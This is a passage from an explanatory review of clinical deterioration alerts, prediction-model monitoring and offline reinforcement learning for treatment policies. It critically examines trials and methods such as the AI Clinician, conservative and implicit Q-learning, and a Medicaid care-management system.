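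Both results can be right. Screened admissions came later in the trial, which ran through the COVID-19 pandemic, and 11.8% of screened patients had COVID-19 on arrival, compared with 5.2% of unscreened patients. Equal death rates in a sicker group would mean something had helped. But the evidence that the alert helped then depends entirely on how well the statistical model separates its effect from the effects of everything else that changed between 2019 and 2021.

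The estimated reduction in deaths also seems too large for the modest change in treatment. The investigators estimated that screening 206 patients prevented one death, which comes to about 143 deaths among the 29,442 screened. Of the 4,299 screened patients who set off the alert, 80.8% got new antibiotics during their stay, against 72.2% of those with a silent alert, a difference of about 370 patients. The share given fluids within 12 hours was 14.4%, against 6.8%, a difference of about 330 patients. Unless earlier treatment of the other patients prevented many of the deaths, the extra treatment would have to have saved roughly two in five of the patients who received it.

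The alert may also have done some harm. The adjusted odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment rose by 20%, and the adjusted odds of *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a gut illness that often follows antibiotics, rose by 30%. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest also rose, although *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* cautions that this may not mean more arrests occurred.

### When the alert summons somebody

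RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, went further and used the score to summon help directly. It used the Epic Deterioration Index, which comes with a widely used records system and recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. A score of 60 or more is classed as red. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* reports that the group chose to send alerts to the rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to deteriorating patients on the wards, rather than to the bedside nurse or the patient's own doctor.

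Nahass and colleagues reported the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. According to RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals. After the system went live, the share of patients the team visited rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjusting for how ill the patients were, the odds of death fell by 18%.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so the alert's apparent benefit includes the effect of anything else that improved over the same years. The adjusted figure is about 3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, for 12 more team visits. Preventing one death for every four extra visits would be a remarkably large effect, even if the team also reached some of its usual patients sooner. The researchers credit the whole programme, including staff education and greater awareness. One of them said the benefit came from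 "the partnership around the algorithm", which may well be true but makes it impossible to tell what the score contributed.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, studied the same index at another hospital with a better design. A score above a threshold triggered an alert and a joint procedure for nurses and doctors. Patients just above the threshold are nearly as ill as patients just below it, but only the first group gets the alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold probably comes from the alert. Among 9,938 patients, the alert was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point fall in escalations, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The estimate applies to patients near the threshold and may not hold for the very sickest.

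The New Jersey programme was supposed to work by prompting more calls to the response team, whereas Gallo and colleagues counted fewer calls as a success. Either reading is defensible, since a call can mean that staff caught a problem early or that they let it worsen. Transfers to intensive care are ambiguous in the same way, so deaths are a better guide than calls or transfers.

### Does a defined response explain the difference?

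These studies suggest that an alert works when it triggers a definite response and fails when it merely informs, though several trials don't fit this pattern. Notifying a nurse or displaying a risk curve had no effect, whereas SCREEN required an assessment and the other two successful programmes had a team or a procedure ready.

The CONCERN trial's result is the hardest to explain if a risk score helps only when it comes with a recommended action. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a very passive warning, a green, yellow or red icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record. The icon interrupted nobody, and the hospitals kept their existing rules about when to escalate care. The analysis included 60,893 hospital stays across 74 randomised hospital units. NEJM Journal Watch reports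 death rates of 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. After adjustment, the rate of death was 36% lower with the icon.

The trial does not establish that a third fewer patients died in hospital, because Rossetti and colleagues stopped following each patient at the first bad event. A patient who went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there counted as a transfer, not a death. Unexpected transfers rose by a quarter in the icon group, which would have moved some deaths out of the count. The extra transfers probably don't explain the whole drop in deaths. On the raw numbers, the icon group had about 58 more transfers and about 133 fewer deaths than the usual-care rates would predict.

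If the icon did save lives, the most likely reason is that it gave doctors new information. An alert based on vital signs may only repeat what the team already knows. CONCERN relies mainly on how nurses chart, rather than on blood pressure or laboratory results, which doctors can see for themselves. The theory is that a worried nurse checks a patient more often and writes more notes than the rules require. The researchers estimate that the icon alerts doctors to that worry up to 42 hours earlier than other warning systems would.

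*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports another randomised trial that found fewer deaths after alerts based on heart tracings. Among patients with high-risk tracings, 0.2% in the alert group died of heart problems, against 2.4% in the control group. The confidence interval for this reduction is very wide, from 44% to 99%. The alert group received more intensive care, but the researchers say they do not yet fully understand how the alert reduced deaths.

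In other trials, alerts were tied to a response but showed no benefit. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* sent warnings about 571 patients either directly to the rapid response team or to nobody. In the first group, 17.8% of patients were transferred to intensive care, compared with 18.2% in the second. With so few patients, the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and transfers are the ambiguous measure just described, but the result does not support the theory.

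Clinical Trials Arena reports a 2026 trial in which an AI tool gave doctors feedback on whether they had followed SEP-1, the American quality standard for sepsis care. Compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without. The trial found no significant effect on deaths or intensive care, but with 301 patients it was far too small to rule one out.

Kaiser Permanente's telephone programme for discharged patients was a definite response too, yet it seemed to do little for those at highest risk.

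A defined response probably helps, but apparently an alert can work without one or fail despite having one. It seems to matter at least as much whether the alert contains new information and whether the patients it flags can benefit from what staff then do. None of these trials compared the same score with and without a prescribed response, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

### A score that improves by doing harm

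An ineffective alert wastes time. A score can also do active damage while its measured accuracy goes up. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one patient at random from those who died and one from those who survived. The AUC is the probability that the score was higher for the one who died, counting a tie as half:

AUC = P(score of the one who died > score of the survivor) + ½ × P(tie)

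A score that ranks every pair of patients correctly has an AUC of 1, and one that ranks them at random has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC measures discrimination, which depends only on the order in which the score puts patients.

In an invented example, two groups of 100 patients all receive a treatment, and 50 die in the first group and 20 in the second. A risk model trained on these records gives everyone in the first group a risk of 50% and everyone in the second 20%. Pairing each of the 70 patients who died with each of the 130 who survived gives 9,100 pairs. The model ranks 4,000 of them correctly and 1,000 wrongly, and ties on the other 4,100. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is (4,000 + 2,050) / 9,100, or about 0.66, which is mediocre.

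The treatment is scarce or unpleasant, so the hospital stops giving it to patients with a poor outlook, who are the first group. Suppose the treatment had been helping them a lot, and without it 80 die. Nothing changes for the second group. There are now 100 deaths and 100 survivors, and of the 10,000 pairs the model ranks 6,400 correctly, ties on 3,200 and gets 400 wrong. The AUC has risen to 0.80. Anyone who watches only the AUC will conclude that the model has improved, even though 30 more patients in every 100 of the first group are dying.

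van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when this happens. Their own example is radiotherapy to relieve symptoms in advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so a centre that wants to spare people pointless treatment might withhold it from them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre would be treating the wrong patients, and the gap in survival that the model predicted would widen. Doctors do use scores in this way. Prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, for instance, are meant to protect patients with a poor outlook from over-treatment.

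In the reverse case, nobody is treated at first, and the hospital then uses the score to find and treat the first group. Deaths in that group fall from 80 to 50, and the AUC falls from 0.80 to 0.66. A hospital that monitored accuracy might then withdraw a score that was helping to save lives. If the response teams in New Jersey prevented deaths among the highest scorers, the Deterioration Index should now predict death there somewhat less well.

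What a change in AUC means therefore depends on who received treatment before and who receives it now:

| Treated before the score | Treated with the score | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients at low risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients at low risk | Harm | Benefit |

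The table applies to a simple setting, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated all of them or none. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave that case to later work. In their simulations, the harmful combination can occur even when the treatment helps on average and its effect differs little between patients, and the AUC can rise by more than 0.1.

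### What to monitor instead

The other standard check is calibration, which tests whether 50% of the patients with a predicted risk of 50% actually die. In the example, the model would fail this check because 80% of them die. But it would also fail in the reversed example, where patients do better than predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can stay calibrated after its introduction only if doctors treat everyone as before, or change treatment only where the change has no effect. A score that is still perfectly calibrated a year after launch may therefore not be changing how doctors treat patients.

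The usual remedy for poor calibration is to refit the model to recent data, but in the harmful case this makes things worse. The refitted model would give the first group a risk of 80%. It would be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.80, and would seem to confirm that these patients could not be helped. Half of them used to survive, but the evidence for that would be in the old records, which the update had replaced.

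Hospitals therefore need to track which treatments patients get, and how many patients die, in each group whose care the score might change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that the monitoring plans of American and European drug regulators focused mostly on predictive performance. Comparing deaths before and after the score is introduced is better, but other changes over the same period can again distort the comparison. They prefer to randomise which staff can see the score and compare how their patients fare. SCREEN did a version of this by using silent alerts on some wards, so the investigators could follow patients who would have set off a warning there even though staff received none.

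## How does reinforcement learning turn past records into a treatment rule?

A sepsis alert leaves the choice of treatment to the doctor, whereas a policy specifies a dose. To learn a policy from past records, researchers choose a group of patients, divide their care into separate decisions, and define the states, actions and reward. A computer then estimates the value of each action in each state, and the policy selects the action with the highest estimated value.

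The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which suggests doses of fluid and vasopressor for adults with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, describe how they built it. The system is now mainly of historical interest, but much of the later work on sepsis copies its design.

### Turning charts into decisions

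Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston database. They used 17,083 admissions of adults with a suspected infection and signs of failing organs, after excluding patients whose doctors appeared to have stopped treatment because it was futile. Those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive, so judging their choices by survival would have trained the program on misleading examples.

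The researchers used each patient's records from up to 24 hours before the estimated start of sepsis until 48 hours after it, divided into four-hour blocks, so each patient contributes at most 18 decisions. Within each block, they averaged measurements such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. Four hours is a long time in septic shock. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) concede that the interval is coarse and call it a first compromise between having enough data and capturing rapid changes. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) report that it still became the convention.

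Each block then needs a state. A clustering method, k-means, sorted the blocks into 750 groups of similar ones using 48 variables from the records, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatments already received. Each group became a state, and two further states stand for death and discharge. The method then treats any two patients in the same state as interchangeable.

The number of states is also a compromise, because using too few groups very different patients together, while using too many leaves too few patients in each state to learn from. The training set (80% of the admissions) comes to roughly 200,000 blocks, an average of about ten for each combination of the 750 states and 25 possible actions. Most combinations have fewer, because 20 of the 25 actions include a vasopressor and only about a third of the patients ever received one.

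The 25 actions combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. In each case the lowest level is none, and the other four are quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. The researchers converted all vasopressors into an equivalent dose of norepinephrine, so the AI Clinician can advise a higher vasopressor dose for the man in septic shock, but not whether the extra should be vasopressin. It also has no actions for antibiotics, ventilation or surgery, because covering them would have required far more data.

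The reward is +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards and a discount factor of 0.99. Rewarding good blood pressure would have given quicker feedback, but Komorowski and colleagues note that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets. Extra fluid can also improve a patient's blood pressure and urine output but later harm the organs.

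Other teams have made different choices at each of these steps. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem again with the same database in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied drugs that make the body shed fluid, in Michigan patients who needed oxygen, in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*. The daily decisions in their study start at 6 am because doctors there make most treatment decisions on the rounds that follow.

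| | AI Clinician | Liu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Fluid and vasopressor | Fluid and vasopressor | Loop diuretic |
| Hospital or intensive-care stays | 17,083 | 21,189 | 36,570 |
| Time step | 4 hours | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| States | 750 | 200 | 60 |
| Actions | 25 | 30 | 2 (give or don't give) |
| Reward | ±100 for 90-day survival or death | ±1 for discharge or death | ±100 for survival or death by discharge or day 8 |

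The choice of reward affects the recommended treatment. Liu and colleagues tried adding a smaller reward every four hours, equal to the fall in the patient's predicted risk of death. With the same patients, states and actions, the average recommended amount of fluid fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours, and the share of doctors' decisions that the policy rejected as inferior fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. Because this reward depends on a risk model, the model's weaknesses become part of the learning procedure. For example, a treatment that lowers blood lactate could earn the reward without making the patient more likely to survive.

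### Working backwards from survival

The next task is to estimate the Q-values. A Q-value includes the rewards from every later decision, so it seems to require knowing the whole future. The Bellman equation avoids this by defining each Q-value in terms of those one step later:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient is in state s′ at the next decision, and the sum is over all possible next states. The max means that from s′ onwards the patient gets whichever action a′ has the highest Q-value.

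An invented patient faces two treatment decisions, one after the other. The reward is 1 if he survives and 0 if he dies, and γ is 1, so a Q-value is a chance of survival. Treatment A stabilises 60% of patients like him, and treatment B stabilises 50%. Stable patients survive 90% of the time. If the first treatment fails, doctors can then achieve at most 30% survival after A, compared with 60% after B.

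Q(A) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66

Q(B) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75

A looks better after one step because more patients are stable. But B is the better choice, because patients in whom it fails have better prospects than those in whom A fails.

The max also matters because it values each treatment as if doctors will make the best choice afterwards. Suppose doctors can follow a failed B with treatment C, after which 60% of patients survive, or treatment D, after which 20% do. In the past they chose D three times out of four, so only 30% of these patients survived. Overall survival after B was then 0.45 + 0.15, or 60%, compared with 66% after A. A study comparing everyone who got A with everyone who got B would favour A, even if researchers had randomised that first choice. The Bellman equation calculates B's value on the assumption that doctors will use C from now on, so it can find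 a better plan than their usual practice. B's value of 0.75 is correct only if doctors do use C when B fails.

### What the AI Clinician reported

To apply the equation, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often patients moved from each state to each other state after each action, and used these frequencies as the probabilities. They then used a standard procedure called policy iteration to find the treatment policy. It starts with a random policy, works out the value of every state under it, switches each state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats until the policy stops changing.

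They calculated separate Q-values for what the doctors had done. A program went through the recorded decisions again and again, nudging each estimate towards what came next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In this formula, α sets the size of the nudge, and a′ is the action the doctors took at the next step, whether or not it was the best one.

The 750 states depend on where the clustering starts, so the researchers built 500 versions and kept the one with the best guaranteed score on held-out Boston patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions from a separate Philips database. On the scale from −100 to +100, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received a vasopressor 30% of the time under the policy, compared with 17% in practice.

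The figure of 84.5 is suspiciously high. The reward for survival comes at the end of the record, after about 14 steps on average in the Boston data, and by then discounting has reduced it from 100 to about 87. A value of 84.5 would therefore mean that only about 2% of patients died, but 16.4% of the patients in the test database died in hospital. The figure was estimated by reweighting old records, a method that can go badly wrong. Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment.

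### Why rare treatments look too good

When some Q-values are wrong, the max in the Bellman equation tends to select ones that are too high. Suppose the records contain 300 patients in whom B failed. Of these, 75 received C, 222 received D, and 3 received an unusual treatment, E. By luck, all three patients given E survived, so E's survival rate in the records is 100%, although its true rate is 40%.

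Ordinary Q-learning picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it chooses E and calculates the value of B as 0.45 + 0.5 × 1.0, or 0.95. In reality, B followed by E saves 65% of patients, which is worse than B followed by C and slightly worse than A. The inflated estimate for the second decision also distorts the first. With 18 steps, the error can spread back through many decisions.

Such luck is common when there are many actions. If a treatment has a 40% survival rate, three out of three patients will survive it about 6% of the time. With 20 such treatments, each given to three patients, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is nearly three in four, and taking the maximum will then select a treatment with a perfect record.

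Neural networks make the problem worse because they produce a Q-value for every action, including those no patient received, whereas a table of counts has a blank where nobody tried a treatment. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that a program that learns by trial and error would soon correct these overestimates, because it would try the overrated action and see the result. When a program learns from a fixed set of records, it can't try the action, so it never gets that correction.

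The effect can ruin a policy. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports tests on Atari video games in which the algorithms then available, trained on fixed data, played worse than the policy that produced the data. In medicine, Raghu and colleagues' sepsis system used double Q-learning, which helps reduce overestimation caused by ordinary noise but can't supply outcomes for treatments that don't appear in the records.

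The simplest precaution is to forbid rare actions. Komorowski and colleagues dropped any transition that appeared fewer than five times, a rule that would exclude E. They later reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the AI Clinician still recommended an action that doctors had chosen at most 5% of the time.

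Lee and colleagues used a stricter method that avoids actions doctors were unlikely to choose and penalizes those with uncertain results. It also leaves the decision to the doctor wherever the choice seems to make little difference. The final policy did so in 36 of the 60 states, agreed with the majority of doctors in 22, and departed clearly from usual practice in only 2. Such a policy has less potential benefit than the AI Clinician, but doctors could check two disagreements by hand.

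### Copying the doctors

Researchers need to know whether these methods beat plain imitation before trusting them. Behaviour cloning, the imitation method, trains a model to predict which action the doctors would take in each state. It ignores the reward, which prevents lucky results from misleading it but also stops it from learning from bad ones. After B failed, a clone would choose D because most doctors did.

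Cloning is a useful baseline because a more complicated method can do worse. *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods on simulated treatment. One offline RL method scored lower than cloning, but others, including the two described next, clearly beat the simulated standard of care.

Some researchers would stop at cloning. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) proposes building treatment policies from a readable model of what doctors do, on the grounds that such policies draw on the doctors' combined expertise and are easier to evaluate. This is sensible where most doctors are right and a few do something odd, but it would not help the patients who need C.

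### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) keeps the Bellman equation but adds a penalty for optimism about actions that are rare in the data. In a common version, Kumar and colleagues choose the Q-values that minimise the following, averaged over the records:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average Q of the recorded actions] + ½ × (Bellman error)²

The Bellman error is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and minimising it alone would be ordinary Q-learning. The part in square brackets is the penalty. Its first term is the logarithm of the sum of exp Q(s, a) over all possible actions, which gives a smoothed version of the highest Q-value. Its second term is the average Q-value of the actions the doctors took. Minimising the penalty therefore pushes down high Q-values and pushes up the Q-values of actions that appear often in the records. The number α sets the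 penalty's strength and is unrelated to the α in the earlier formula.

Applied to the 300 patients in whom B failed, it gives these Q-values:

| Treatment after B fails | Patients | Survival in the records | Q-value with α = 0.1 | Q-value with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 75 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| D | 222 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| E | 3 | 100% | −0.54 | −2.2 |

With a mild penalty, E ranks last and the policy correctly picks C. With a strong penalty, the policy picks D, the worst of the three, because doctors used it most. The negative values are no longer survival probabilities, but they still rank the treatments. α controls how far the policy can depart from doctors' usual choices, and nobody can find the best setting by trying several on patients.

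Kumar and colleagues prove that a large enough α keeps the estimated value of a policy at or below its true value, and that the α required shrinks as the data grow. In the version above, this guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so a single Q-value can still be too high, as D's is when α is 1. On benchmarks made up mostly of robot tasks and video games, CQL often scored two to five times as high as earlier methods. On several datasets collected from people, it was the only method that beat cloning.

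CQL doesn't always beat cloning. *Offline RL for Adaptive Policy Retrieval in Prior Authorization* (2026) describes a system that looks up insurance rules before deciding whether to approve a request. CQL and a clone both reached 92.0% accuracy, and both used 20 look-ups, because CQL's penalty had reinforced the exhaustive searching already present in the data. The extra searching is a minor waste in an insurance office, but if the habit in the data is D, repeating it leaves the patients' death rate unchanged.

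CQL is nonetheless a standard choice in medical research. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026), for instance, uses CQL for its main policy and cloning as the baseline.

### Implicit Q-learning

Another approach is to avoid estimating the value of unrecorded actions. The formula for the doctors' own Q-values already does this, since it uses only the action they took next. But it averages over good and bad choices, so B would keep its value of 0.60. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, give the better actions more weight in the average.

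Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates a value V(s) for each state from the Q-values of the recorded actions. An ordinary average minimises the squared errors and treats errors in both directions alike. IQL instead multiplies the squared error by τ when the Q-value is above V and by 1 − τ when it is below. The resulting estimate, called an expectile, equals the ordinary average when τ = 0.5 and approaches the highest Q-value in the data as τ approaches 1.

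Leave E aside for a moment. A quarter of the patients got C (0.6) and the rest got D (0.2). With τ = 0.5, the value of the state is 0.30, which is what the doctors achieved. With τ = 0.9 it is 0.50, and with τ = 0.99 it is 0.59, close to the 0.60 that C can deliver. IQL then updates the Q-values for the previous decision using V in place of the max:

Q(s, a) ≈ r(s, a) + γ × average V(s′)

Kostrikov and colleagues keep these two steps separate because favouring better outcomes directly would make a treatment look good if a patient recovered by chance. Q first averages over everyone who received the same treatment, and V then favours the better treatments. The final policy is a weighted form of cloning, which copies the doctors' actions but gives more weight to those whose Q-value is above V.

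This averaging is reliable only when it covers enough patients. Adding the three lucky patients who got E back to the data raises the value with τ = 0.99 to 0.65, more than any of the three treatments can achieve. With τ = 0.9, the value rises only from 0.50 to 0.52. IQL thus protects against overvaluing treatments that nobody tried, but it protects much less when a few patients tried them. The second case is at least as common in a hospital database, where many combinations of state and dose have only a handful of patients.

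### What neither method can repair

CQL and IQL both address the problem of too little data. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of statistical problems in RL, treats unmeasured confounding as a separate problem, and more caution about rare actions doesn't help with it. If the state doesn't capture how sick the patients on vasopressin were, the drug's Q-value will be too low. Neither method will correct this, because thousands of records seem to support the low value. Liu and colleagues found this kind of bias against aggressive treatment in their own policies and reduced it by redefining the states.

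Cautious methods also don't correct errors in how the problem is set up. If the reward favours the wrong outcome, a cautious method will still pursue that outcome. Distorting the timing of decisions can also produce a worse treatment rule. In Frost and colleagues' diabetes simulator, CQL and IQL outperformed the simulated clinician when they learned from decisions at their original times, but did worse than the clinician when they learned from four-hour blocks.

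CQL penalises high values for unusual actions in familiar states. But as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, a new policy may lead patients, after a few steps, into states that were rare in the records. Guarded CQL, a variant that *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) includes among representative offline methods, also penalises high values in poorly covered states. This can make a policy more likely to avoid those states, but it provides no guidance on how to treat a patient who reaches one.

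### When one decision is enough

Reinforcement learning (RL) is necessary only when a treatment affects later treatment choices. For a single decision, the last term of the Bellman equation disappears, and Q(s, a) is the expected outcome of treatment a for a patient in state s. The difference between the Q-values of two treatments in the same state is a treatment effect. A hospital deciding whether to enrol a patient in a programme of follow-up calls, as Kaiser Permanente did, can therefore use a treatment-effect model instead of RL.

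If the hospital can also experiment, it can use a contextual bandit, which Gazi and colleagues define as a one-step decision process. The program receives a patient's characteristics, chooses a treatment, records the result and adjusts its choice for the next patient. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who selects treatments based on patients' histories and symptoms. Unlike full RL, a bandit doesn't choose treatments to influence which situation comes next.

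That makes a bandit easier to train, but it would compare A and B only by their immediate results, so it would always choose A if the reward were stability. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Bandit Structure in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes the trade-off. A bandit may never find the best policy when actions have long-term effects, while full RL wastes data on learning about those effects when there are none.

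*Policy Optimization for Personalized Interventions in Behavioral Health* (2023) examines Keheala, a service that contacts patients to keep them on their treatment. A bandit matched the existing rule's results with 23 contacts a day instead of 26, a modest gain. Full reinforcement learning could in principle have planned further ahead, but would have needed much more data than the service had.

Some methods compromise between the two. A smaller discount factor makes a policy more short-sighted but its estimates less erratic, and Gazi and colleagues list this among the usual ways to cope with scarce data. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a phone app that suggests short bursts of activity. Its method allows for one kind of delayed effect, the burden of recent suggestions, and assumes that nothing else about the user's situation depends on what the app did earlier. This assumption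 is probably not quite true, but it leaves far less to estimate.

Treatment of septic shock is harder to simplify, because fluid that raises blood pressure now may collect in the lungs by tomorrow. Even so, some questions about it don't need RL. The VASSPR investigators can compare their two thresholds for starting vasopressin without estimating Q-values, although they will learn only about those two rules.

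## Which decisions have these systems been built for, and what do they report?

Most of the examples so far concern septic shock, where staff revise treatment by the hour and usually know within weeks whether the patient has survived. Researchers have also applied RL to slower decisions, such as which cholesterol drug to prescribe, and to some that don't involve drugs. The gains reported below come from old records, simulated patients or both, and it isn't always obvious which.

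### The next step for a care manager

Waymark, the company that reordered its call list by estimated benefit, has also used RL to suggest what its staff should do for each patient. *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations* (Basu, 2025) describes a system trained and tested on the records of 3,175 people in Virginia and Washington. A risk model had already identified these people as likely to need emergency or hospital care, so the system adds a recommendation for each person on an existing risk list.

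The system chooses one of nine actions at a time: support with substance use, mental health or a chronic condition; help with food, housing, transport, utilities or childcare; or watchful waiting. It receives a negative reward when the patient has an emergency visit or hospital stay, and a positive one when the patient's calculated risk falls. It also receives bonuses when the patient avoids an acute event and when the action matches the patient's main area of need. The matching bonus rewards actions that fit the designers' view of what the patient needs, whether or not those actions help.

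The learning method is SARSA (state–action–reward–state–action). It uses the same formula that the AI Clinician's developers used to value the doctors' own decisions, so a SARSA Q-value estimates what happens if staff take an action now and then carry on as usual.

Basu presents this as a safety advantage that keeps recommendations close to established practice. But it is only the later steps that follow established practice. The system still picks the highest of nine Q-values for the present step, and its choices turned out to be very different from the staff's:

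| Action | Staff | SARSA |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic condition support | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |

More substance use support may well be a good idea, since 20% of the patients had a substance use disorder. But staff chose it in fewer than one in a thousand decisions, so the records contain almost no evidence of its effects.

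The study estimates that SARSA would cut the share of patients with an acute event from 58% to 46%, or one fewer for about every eight patients. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 2.2 to 21.8 percentage points. No patient received the recommendations. Instead, the study used a second neural network to predict how each of 318 held-out patients would fare under the staff's choices and under SARSA's, and compared the two. This network had an AUC of 0.78, which is respectable for predicting outcomes under the care patients actually received. But it is little evidence of how well the network predicts outcomes under substance use support, because hardly any patients received it.

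As a check, Basu combined a model of outcomes with a model of how staff chose their actions, and got a similar reduction of 11.2 points. This agreement doesn't support Basu's conclusion that unmeasured confounding is unlikely to matter much, because both estimates use the same recorded variables and could share the same error. Basu also interprets the results as showing that nobody would do worse under SARSA, but some patients could be harmed even if outcomes improve on average.

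The fairness analysis used equalised odds discrepancy, the largest difference between groups in true-positive or false-positive rates. The discrepancy fell from 5.3% to 3.8% between men and women, and from 8.9% to 5.6% between racial and ethnic groups. The 5.6% is still above the 5% that the study treats as acceptable. This measure makes sense for a prediction but is hard to interpret for a choice among nine kinds of help. Small numbers are also a problem. If the test group resembled the whole cohort, it had about 38 Black, 16 Hispanic and 3 Asian patients.

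Two coders also reviewed the charts of 200 patients for whom SARSA and the staff had chosen differently. They identified seven themes, all favourable to SARSA. For example, they credited it with linking poor housing to breathing problems and lack of food to diabetes. These findings are hard to reconcile with the table, in which SARSA recommends housing help less than a third as often as the staff did and food help about a ninth as often. The reviewers may have found real cases of good advice, but a sample like this can't show whether the patients who lost food or housing help were worse off. Basu and the other five authors all work for Waymark, and they call for a randomised trial.

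### Cholesterol drugs and diuretics

Duramax learned to choose lipid-modifying drugs to prevent cardiovascular disease, a decision whose results take years to appear. The records contained more than 200 of these drugs. *Optimizing long term disease prevention with reinforcement learning* (2025) describes how the system was trained on 3.6 million months of treatment and tested on a separate group of patients with 29.7 million months.

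Duramax's policy had an estimated value of 93, compared with 68 for the clinicians. These values are total rewards, so the 25-point gap does not translate directly into heart attacks prevented. Cardiovascular risk was also 6% lower when clinicians' decisions agreed with Duramax. This result comes from a concordance analysis, which compares patients whose care matched a policy's advice with patients whose care did not. People who see their doctor regularly and take their tablets may be more likely to end up on the recommended drug, and they would probably have fewer heart attacks anyway. A small amount of this confounding could produce a 6% difference.

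The Michigan policy for loop diuretics, by contrast, decides each morning whether a patient should receive one that day. Lee and colleagues trained it on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019. By reweighting the old records, they estimated that it would lower mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, though the 95% confidence interval for the reduction just includes zero. For the 2,152 stays that passed through one of the two states where the policy's decision differs from that of most doctors, they estimated a fall from 3.8% to 2.2%, with an interval that excludes zero.

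Nearly all of the estimated benefit comes from patients who passed through those two states. A reduction of 1.6 percentage points in their 2,152 stays is about 34 fewer deaths, and a reduction of 0.5 points across all 6,805 stays is about 35. Doctors gave patients in those states a diuretic about a third of the time, while the policy always recommends one. These patients were older than average, and their blood tests suggested excess fluid and mildly impaired kidneys. Lee and colleagues think the kidney results may explain the doctors' reluctance. If doctors withheld the drug from patients who looked frailer than their records suggested, the estimate would overstate the drug's benefit.

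This claim is still much easier to test than the Medicaid result, because doctors gave the drug to hundreds of patients in those states and withheld it from hundreds more. The estimate was also possible because the policy leaves unimportant decisions to the doctor. When the researchers removed that rule, none of the resulting policies resembled past practice closely enough to be evaluated reliably.

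### What a simulator removes and what it adds

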